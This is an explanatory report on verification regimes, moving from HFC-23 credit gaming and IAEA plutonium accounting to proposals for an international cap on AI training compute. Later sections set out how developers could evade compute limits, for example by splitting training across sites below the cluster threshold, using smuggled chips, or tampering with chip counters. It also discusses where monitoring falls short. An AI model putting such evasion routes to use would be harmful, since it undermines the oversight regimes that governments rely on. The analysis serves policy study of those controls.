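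The treaty's formulas use figures that governments supply, so they leave out undeclared gas. An auditor could have confirmed that the production, import and export figures all agreed and still have missed the new factories. The stations gave other countries evidence that did not depend on the producers' honesty or the Chinese government's records. A training run leaves a much vaguer physical trace, because outsiders may detect a data centre's heat or electricity use, but they cannot tell from either how many operations went into a particular model.

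### Credits for destroying HFC-23

A badly designed reward can lead a plant to produce more of the gas that regulators want to eliminate. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, an unwanted by-product with more than 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. In the 2000s, the carbon market set up under the Kyoto Protocol gave plants in developing countries credits for destroying HFC-23. Companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their emission limits.

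The ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 is usually between 1.5 and 4 percent, and the operator can partly control it. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, and each tonne of destroyed HFC-23 earns 11,700 credits, the conversion rate used at the time. At an assumed price of €10 per credit:

| HFC-23 ratio | HFC-23 destroyed | Credits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 tonnes | 234,000 | €2.3 million |
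| 3% | 30 tonnes | 351,000 | €3.5 million |

Destruction cost very little, so the operator could earn more than €1 million extra by running the process less efficiently. The credits could be worth more than the refrigerant itself. The scheme's designers anticipated this and limited both the ratio and the amount of HCFC-22 that could earn credits, but a plant below either limit still gained by raising its ratio or output to that limit.

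In *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider examined the plants' monitoring reports and found that some plants produced less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it than in periods when they could. This is strong evidence because the same plants behaved differently under different rewards. In a 2015 study of projects in Russia, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that plants raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn them additional credits.

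The United Nations board that ran the scheme tightened its limits, and the EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013. EU law now requires producers and importers to show that any HFC-23 created as a by-product was destroyed or recovered. A plant that makes more HFC-23 therefore has more to dispose of and earns nothing for it.

### Evasion and the overall fall

Smuggled CFCs were a small amount compared with the cut in legal production. Down To Earth reports that Du Pont and other producers reduced their output from 800,000 tonnes in 1987 to 156,000 tonnes by the mid-1990s, a fall of 644,000. Even EFCTC's estimate of 38,000 tonnes of illegal trade is 6 percent of that reduction. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

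Official figures for European HFC supply exclude smuggled gas, so they overstate the reduction. Recorded supply fell by 47 percent between 2015 and 2019, from about 180 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to 95 million. If smugglers added 16.3 million tonnes in 2019, as EIA estimated they did in 2018, the true fall was about 38 percent. If they added an amount equal to 30 percent of the quota, the true fall was about 30 percent. Even on that higher estimate of smuggling, the system achieved well over half of the recorded reduction. Recorded supply has since fallen further, to 58.9 million tonnes in 2024, according to EFCTC.

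The effect on emissions takes longer to appear because equipment leaks gas for years after being filled. The Commission estimated that the 2014 law had prevented 44 million tonnes of emissions by 2019, but its model does not include smuggled gas. If EIA's estimate of smuggling is right, the gas smuggled in a single year would eventually cancel more than a third of that reduction, unless technicians recovered it.

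Substitutes helped the quota work despite the evasion. Supermarkets could install refrigeration that used carbon dioxide or propane, and those that did no longer needed HFCs, legal or smuggled. The Commission calculated that switching technology had cost about €6 per tonne of emissions avoided, compared with the €16 it had predicted for 2030.

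## Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have a right of entry in most countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave foreign inspectors no right to enter the Chinese factories that were making CFC-11. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks national accounts of uranium and plutonium and sends inspectors to compare them with the actual material. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to show that none of the material has gone into weapons. They do not limit how much a country may own.

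### Declarations, inspections and seals

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each government declares its entire stock and the facilities that hold it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count containers, weigh some of them and take samples for analysis.

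Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can assume that the contents have not changed and don't need to measure them again. A broken seal means only that someone may have opened the container, so inspectors have to remeasure the contents.

The agency's detection goal is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values, which allow for losses during manufacture:

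- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235); and
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

A country may lawfully hold hundreds of significant quantities of nuclear material, so it gains nothing by keeping its declared stock just below one. But a country that wanted to divert plutonium from its declared stock would have a reason to take less than one significant quantity (8 kg) at a time.

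### The material balance

Inspectors look for missing material by calculating a balance for each plant over a fixed period:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in used reactor fuel, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 410 kg. That leaves 400 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 410 = 40 kg unaccounted for, or five significant quantities.

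A gap in the balance does not prove that anyone took material. If the plant measures its receipts with an error of 1 percent, the receipts figure alone could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is treated as the standard error, inspectors who accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm would have to ignore any gap below about 130 kg. Someone would have to take about 260 kg before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of noticing from the balance alone.

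More measurements help only if the errors are random. If the plant receives its plutonium in 400 batches and each measurement is independently off by 1 percent, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 4 kg. An instrument that always reads 1 percent too high puts the total off by the full 80 kg.

The agency could also calculate the balance every month. Each month's receipts would be about 670 kg, and a 1 percent error would be 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But the operator may have to stop work to measure everything, and a thief could take 5 kg a month and have 60 kg after a year. Inspectors can add up the monthly balances, much as an aggregation rule adds up split transactions, but then any constant instrument error adds up too.

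### The gap at Tokai

In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, had produced 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was nearly 26 significant quantities, or about 3 percent of the 6,890 kg that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported the plant had extracted.

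In April the government reduced the gap to 59 kg and blamed a computational error for the first figure (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003). The lower figure is still more than seven significant quantities, but less than 1 percent of the plant's output over 25 years.

The IAEA acknowledged that the plant had not adequately measured the material it sent to waste storage, but remained confident that nobody had diverted any (UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003)). The agency based its confidence partly on its own measurements, having inspected the plant since 1977. But Japan did not agree to random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996, so for the first 19 years a dishonest operator could have attributed some missing plutonium to waste that inspectors were not sampling.

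Small gaps between a plant's records and its measured stock are normal, and sometimes the plant has more plutonium than its records imply. Tokai had 0.6 kg more in 2005, according to *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005* by CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power. At the newer Rokkasho plant, CNIC's figures for 2007 show an opening stock of 737 kg, 1,880 kg of newly separated plutonium and a closing stock of 2,612 kg. The closing stock is 5 kg less than the first two figures combined, and the operator divided that difference among waste, radioactive decay and material unaccounted for.

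Reporting definitions can cause larger errors than measuring instruments. Japan's public plutonium declarations for 2011 and 2012 left out 640 kg of plutonium in fresh fuel loaded into a reactor in March 2011. The reactor never started, so the fuel was neither used nor in storage for unused fuel, and did not fit any reporting category (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations*, 2014). These declarations are separate from the safeguards accounts, so the omission does not mean that inspectors had lost track of the fuel.

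### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactor fuel and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium in places it had not declared. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much broader powers, and they found a large secret programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had been visiting for years, in buildings that their routine inspections did not cover.

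Inspections of declared fuel still had some value. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to make a bomb quickly from its declared highly enriched fuel, before inspectors could react. The war interrupted this plan. But most of the programme did not depend on declared material, so more accurate balances would not have revealed it.

The IAEA changed its rules in two ways. First, it asked governments to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously they had only needed to provide the design 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, which let them build almost an entire plant in secret. Iran accepted the earlier deadline in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would go back to the old one. It later used that reversal to justify not disclosing its underground enrichment plant at Fordow until September 2009. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran's agreement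 did not allow it to change the deadline on its own.

Second, in 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to sign. Those that do must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces with a cloth to collect microscopic particles. These particles can remain after the owner has removed the equipment. Using this method, inspectors found processed uranium at three undeclared locations in Iran, and the agency reported the unanswered questions to its board in 2020.

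A country can also stop applying the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. The agency has only limited authority over weapons research that involves no nuclear material. Its former head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it had no mandate to look for every computer study on weapons.

### Reduced reporting for countries with little material

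Since the 1970s, the IAEA has offered a "small quantities protocol" to countries with very little nuclear material. The original version suspended most inspections and detailed reporting if a country had no more than about 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and no material in a nuclear facility.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's original small quantities protocol spared countries without nuclear industries much needless paperwork, but it also suspended the checks that would show whether they qualified. They did not have to file an opening inventory, and inspectors could not make routine visits to look for undeclared material. California's SB 53 likewise leaves developers to judge for themselves whether they are below its threshold.

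The IAEA's board revised the protocol on 20 September 2005. Countries with the new version must provide an initial inventory, report a decision to build a nuclear facility and accept inspections. A country that has or plans such a facility cannot use the protocol.

The board could not impose the revised text on countries that already had the original. By mid-2020, 63 countries had the revised text and 31 still had the original, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (2022). Saudi Arabia, for example, obtained the original shortly before the 2005 change and later began building a research reactor under it.

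### The limits in the 2015 Iran agreement

Ordinary safeguards set no quota, but Iran accepted several in its July 2015 agreement with six major powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. For 15 years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, enriched to at most 3.67 percent uranium-235. The agreement also put Iran's needs for heavy water at 130 tonnes. Some reactors that use heavy water are well suited to producing plutonium, although heavy water itself is not nuclear material.

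According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), 300 kg of the gas contains 202.8 kg of uranium. At 3.67 percent enrichment, that includes about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount in one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Iran therefore could not have made a bomb from the permitted stock alone, and the quota left a margin for measurement errors.

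A Joint Commission of the parties decided what counted toward the limits. It made some of these decisions before the agreement took effect on 16 January 2016 and initially kept them confidential.

| Material | Decision | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Waste and sludge containing low-enriched uranium | Unrecoverable, so outside the 300 kg | A government in a hurry for a bomb might recover it anyway |
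| Uranium left in the pipes of a powder plant | Outside the 300 kg if Iran flushed the equipment with depleted uranium and built no recovery plant for 15 years | The dilution might be incomplete or reversible |
| Heavy water above 130 tonnes | Could wait abroad for a buyer | Iran still controlled it |

The amounts were large compared with the quota. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran had more than 100 kg of waste containing low-enriched uranium when it made the agreement. The uranium itself would have weighed less. *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) puts the uranium in the powder plant at 100 to 200 kg and cites an official who said that some Iranian facilities would not have complied on the first day without the exemptions.

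At the powder plant, the commission tried to make "unrecoverable" testable. Under the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2017), Iran had to feed depleted uranium through the equipment until the mixture coming out was no more enriched than natural uranium. The IAEA would verify this, and Iran had up to 120 days during which the material did not count. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comment on New Joint Commission Decision to Address Iran's Hold Up Material* warned that Iran might still recover the enriched uranium if it built a suitable plant. The commission had made the exemption conditional on Iran not doing so, but that condition would offer little protection if Iran abandoned the agreement.

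The EU office that coordinated the commission said its documents were "merely providing clarifications", but the Washington Institute counted four that granted Iran concessions beyond the published text. The parties were entitled to interpret their own agreement, and the IAEA reported in November 2016 that Iran was within the 300 kg limit, so the exemptions are weak evidence of a breach. The critics' objection to secrecy is stronger. The documents became public only in December 2016, nearly a year after the agreement took effect. Before then, outsiders had to rely on people like Albright and Stricker, who reported the exemptions that September but did not know how much uranium the exempted waste contained.

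### Heavy water abroad and at home

In its *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), the JCPOA Joint Commission told Iran to move its excess heavy water abroad, where it would remain under IAEA verification until Iran sold it. Iran stored some in Oman, and the United States bought 32 tonnes. Albright and Stricker called the storage abroad a loophole because Iran could keep producing heavy water without a buyer. But moving the heavy water abroad made it harder for Iran to use in a reactor, which served part of the limit's purpose.

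Iran also exceeded the limit at home. Its stock reached 130.9 tonnes in February 2016, according to a Reuters report republished by Human Rights Voices, and 130.1 tonnes that November. The November excess was a little over two days' output at the production plant's nominal capacity of 16 tonnes a year. Iran did not hide that excess and prepared to ship out 5 tonnes.

Whether this was a breach depends on the agreement's wording. Space Daily's *UN watchdog chides Iran on nuclear deal* reports that the agreement put Iran's "needs" at 130 tonnes and said any excess must be "made available for export". Iran could argue that offering the excess for sale was enough. Murphy (2016), in *U.N. Watchdog Says Iran Is Endangering Support for Nuclear Deal*, describes the limit as "soft". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* calls the excess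 an unjustified violation and notes that Iran kept producing for two weeks after reaching 130 tonnes.

The IAEA reported quantities, but no independent body could settle whether Iran had complied, so each government decided for itself. A firm ceiling of 130 tonnes, with a separate allowance for heavy water awaiting shipment, would have avoided most of the argument.

### What became of the limits

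President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. From July 2019, the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding several limits. Iran argued that the renewed sanctions entitled it to stop complying, but Britain, France and Germany disagreed. In November 2019, Iran reported that its heavy water had again passed 130 tonnes (IAEA, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2019). In February 2021, it ended the extra monitoring required by the agreement.

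On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its ordinary safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The agency has still not inspected the plant and is growing more concerned about it (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In August 2025, the three European governments triggered the return of earlier UN resolutions against Iran, and the 2015 agreement has effectively ended.

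The agency stopped almost all its work in Iran when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In November, the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The two stocks total about 45 times the uranium that the 2015 quota allowed. At 60 percent enrichment, the highly enriched stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

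The agency says it cannot rule out diversion, which is different from having evidence of it. Much of the uranium may still be under the rubble, as Iran's foreign minister has said. But a material balance needs a reliable opening stock, and inspectors no longer have one. If they return and find less than 440.9 kg, they may struggle to tell whether the bombing scattered the rest or someone removed it.

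### Nuclear material and AI chips

Some researchers see nuclear safeguards as a model for controlling AI chips. Ansari reviews their arguments and finds similarities between nuclear material and chips. Both have civilian and military uses, require expensive facilities and can be quantified. Both also come from a concentrated supply chain, which lets governments start their accounts with a few producers. Among these researchers, Haydn Belfield proposes a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips, and Baker argues that with some preparation, verification problems would be no worse than those governments have managed in nuclear arms control.

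Chips are easier to count than plutonium because a factory can give each one a serial number, whereas a plant has to estimate the plutonium dissolved in its tanks. Small gaps in the records would still matter. About 800 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. If an authority set its significant quantity at 800 H100s and lost track of 1 percent of a million, the missing 10,000 chips would amount to more than twelve significant quantities.

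The larger difficulty is that an inventory of chips records where they are but not how they are used. Someone who makes a bomb from declared plutonium has to remove it from its peaceful use, which leaves a gap in the material balance. But a data-centre owner can switch declared chips from recommending videos to training a prohibited model, and every chip will still be in its rack at the next inspection. The cluster inspections that some treaty proposals would require therefore have to check how chips are used as well as count them.

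Training also leaves little physical trace. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar data with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find them, though shielded highly enriched uranium can also be hard to detect. Recovering the chips does not recover a trained model that the developer has already copied elsewhere.

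A significant quantity of chips would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, and the IAEA has used a figure of 8 kg for decades. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of at least three each year. At that rate, 800 chips could do in 2029 what takes at least 7,200 in 2027.

Milton Mueller rejects the comparison more fundamentally. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require governments to control computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection is stronger for small models and ordinary hardware than for the largest training runs, which still depend on thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet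 connections, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest clusters. If they can, an authority would have to track many small groups of chips, and the small number of producers would help it less with each year's sales.

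## Proposals for an international cap on training

The compute thresholds in American and European law trigger paperwork and safety duties, but developers may still train models of any size. Some researchers want governments to ban large training runs worldwide. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such a ban, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles with a commentary on each.

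The group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and they call their numbers best guesses. Barnett belongs to the group, so his later paper is not an independent assessment of the draft.

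### Three limits on training

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, on which only they would sit at first. A technical body would run the system and could adjust the numbers, subject to either country's veto.

| Limit | What it does | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Training above this needs approval and monitoring | Hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless |
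| 10^23 FLOP | Bans further training above this on models that predate the agreement | Many of these models are public, so governments cannot stop people running them but can prevent large modifications |
| 10^24 FLOP | Bans new training runs above this | It is below the level at which the drafters expect danger with current methods, and leaves a margin for better ones |

The highest limit is a tenth of the European threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the compute it allows. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit low because they do not know at what scale a model becomes dangerous and consider a limit that is too high far more harmful than one that is too low.

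For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, data and estimated compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

The limit on older models may be too generous. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which made the model far better at mathematics, took about 101,000 GPU-hours. At V3's training speed, that is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, barely over the limit. The draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could propose three runs of 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP each. Inspectors could refuse the later runs, but a cumulative limit would give them clearer grounds to do so.

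### Why clusters need their own limit

A ban on large runs would achieve little if developers could hide the hardware. A developer with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in just over a day. But a limit on cluster size alone, like a hardware quota, would only slow a large run. The draft therefore combines a FLOP limit, which defines the banned runs, with a limit on cluster size, which makes such runs very slow on unmonitored hardware.

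Any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. They also make up the largest cluster that could stay outside the system. Scher and colleagues assume that it runs at the H100's 8-bit speed with 50 percent utilisation:

16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

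10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, the same run would take about five years.

The cluster limit does much less to enforce the two lower training limits. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, which the drafters accept because they see little danger in models of that size. The same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, which is more worrying because that limit protects against changes to already powerful models.

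The draft's appendix sets out when governments should have found clusters of each size:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
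| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadline is equal to or slightly shorter than the time the owner would need to complete a banned run. But Article V of the draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, so the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about the smallest clusters.

### Existing chips and research

Governments would have to find the chips already in use as well as track new ones. New chips may soon provide most of the world's computing power, but the drafters argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

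Owners could keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, while chips in those with fewer than 1,000 would move to monitored sites and their owners would use them remotely. A broken chip would still count until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but members would normally not sell them to countries outside the agreement.

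At monitored sites, operators would declare their computing jobs, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check the declarations. It could also require slow connections between chips, which would make training difficult but still let a site serve users. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine both kinds of limit. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The draft would therefore ban or control research into more efficient general-purpose training, training across dispersed sites, and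 faster AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

National agencies would interview researchers and monitor their employment. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable, but they do not expect complete success. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman (2026) assumes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training methods would still improve by 50 percent a year under the agreement. After five years at that rate, the technical body would have to lower the 10^24 limit to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to hold model ability constant.

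### Training across many small sites

Rahman, who works at the same institute, concludes that a determined developer could exceed the 10^24 limit using sites that are each below the cluster limit. This would break the agreement, since the draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster wherever they are, but the sites would be hard to find.

One remedy is to limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. The draft's definitions include a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, though its appendix on finding chips describes the threshold by computing capacity alone. A memory limit is the least intrusive option because it adds only one figure to a register that governments would already keep, but it would also require some owners of slower machines to register.

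Governments could also lower the cluster limit, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possibility. A cluster of that size would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a developer spreading training across many sites would need about twice as many sites as before, each of which might be discovered. But the rule would then cover laboratories and small firms with about $250,000 of chips. The drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, so the lower limit would extend the rule to many owners whose compliance is hardest to check.

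Barnett suggests that intelligence agencies could search for hidden operations and internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers. Rahman thinks traffic monitoring would probably fail, and favours chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and conventional investigation. Monitoring traffic would expose many innocent users to surveillance for little benefit. Protecting whistleblowers is far less intrusive and would help uncover secret research, so governments should start there. The draft would offer informants asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation.

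It also allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The proposal relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this, but satellite photographs show much less than inspectors could see inside a building.

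### How ready the checks are

Ansari rates monitoring tools by how close they are to practical use. His ratings, together with the draft's account of its precedents, show large differences between the tools.

| Check | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by cloud providers | Providers already collect the data for billing | They do not see private data centres or customers' use of other providers |
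| Inspections | Inspectors have used them for decades under nuclear and missile treaties | Countries may refuse access to military data centres |
| Power and heat monitoring | Sites already meter their power, and satellites can spot very large ones | It cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| Chip registry | A proposal, though manufacturers' sales records offer a starting point | Smuggled chips may have no reliable records |
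| Compute meters built into chips | Designs only | They need years of development and must resist tampering |

Reports from cloud providers are the easiest measure to introduce, but they help least when the suspected violator is a government. Requiring providers to verify who their customers are and who owns them is also technically simple, but a customer refused by one provider can go to another.

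Inspections are the best-tested option, although only for other technologies. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. That precedent suggests countries might also give AI inspectors access, but it does not show that inspectors could recognise a disguised training run.

A registry would be incomplete if its initial inventory missed chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They do not explain the estimate, but even 100,000 unrecorded chips would be a large gap.

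Functions built into chips could eventually replace some inspectors. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a dishonest owner could tamper with them. More secure designs would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor the AI chip, or spread thousands of small switches across the chip that stop it when its permitted computing runs out. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such functions and another four years to deploy them widely enough, so the wait could be five and a half to eight years. The drafters think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, the agreement would depend on inspectors at the sites.

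### The case against a cap

The policy writer Dean Ball argues against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of California's SB 1047. He begins by arguing that cheaper computing pushes governments to raise a fixed threshold, while more efficient training lets capable models fall below a higher one.

He thinks training across several data centres makes this worse. If cloud companies must identify only customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, an evader knows from the rule how small to make each part of a training run. Large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from better ways to train across sites, so he expects progress, though he admits nobody knows how far it will go. He fears that attempts at control would drive AI development underground, as drug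 prohibition did with the drug trade.

The draft's research restrictions directly address this dilemma, which exists only while methods and chips keep improving, but they are its hardest provisions to verify. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers might develop an alternative to today's methods unnoticed. Ball's objection is therefore still serious even for a cap with research limits, though it is stronger against a cap without them.

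Another drawback is the surveillance the agreement would require. Governments would track chips, examine training data and question scientists about their work. The drafters acknowledge that an authoritarian state could abuse these powers, and they would limit them through narrow legal authority, transparency and international control. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect, whereas the surveillance would begin as soon as the agreement took effect.

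International control would also concentrate power. Amendments need only the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could rewrite the agreement for every other member. The drafters argue that a small council is quicker and better reflects which countries lead in AI. They would let it expand, but other countries would have a better reason to join if they were guaranteed a vote on amendments.

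A cap would also mean giving up the benefits of more capable general models, possibly for decades. The drafters reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents put it lower. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent could reasonably reject the agreement, and that disagreement can't be resolved with compute figures.

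Some countries might refuse to join, or might stockpile chips before the agreement began. The drafters estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the leading Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their agreement would give members access to chips and deny it to outsiders. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes against a project.

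They cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. The attacks are also a warning, because inspectors have since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre might destroy its chips, but it would also give the attacked country a strong reason to expel inspectors and hide its remaining chips. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would also enforce the rules abroad. That may be true of the two leading powers, but a country that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see the threat of force as a reason to build in secret.

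### What the 2026 calls to pace AI ask for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the best-known call that year to slow AI development. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The essay does not ask for a compute cap, though companies could express an agreed pace as a limit in FLOP. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

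Dean and Larsen's plan, also from 2026, limits the share of its compute that a company uses to improve capabilities, rather than the size of a training run. A company with 100,000 H100s that cut this share to 20 percent could still use 20,000 of them to train a new model. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half.

Such measures could still prepare the way for a cap. In Scher and colleagues' hypothetical timetable, the United States and China start by sharing information and then notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate the ban in the third stage and put it into force in the fourth.
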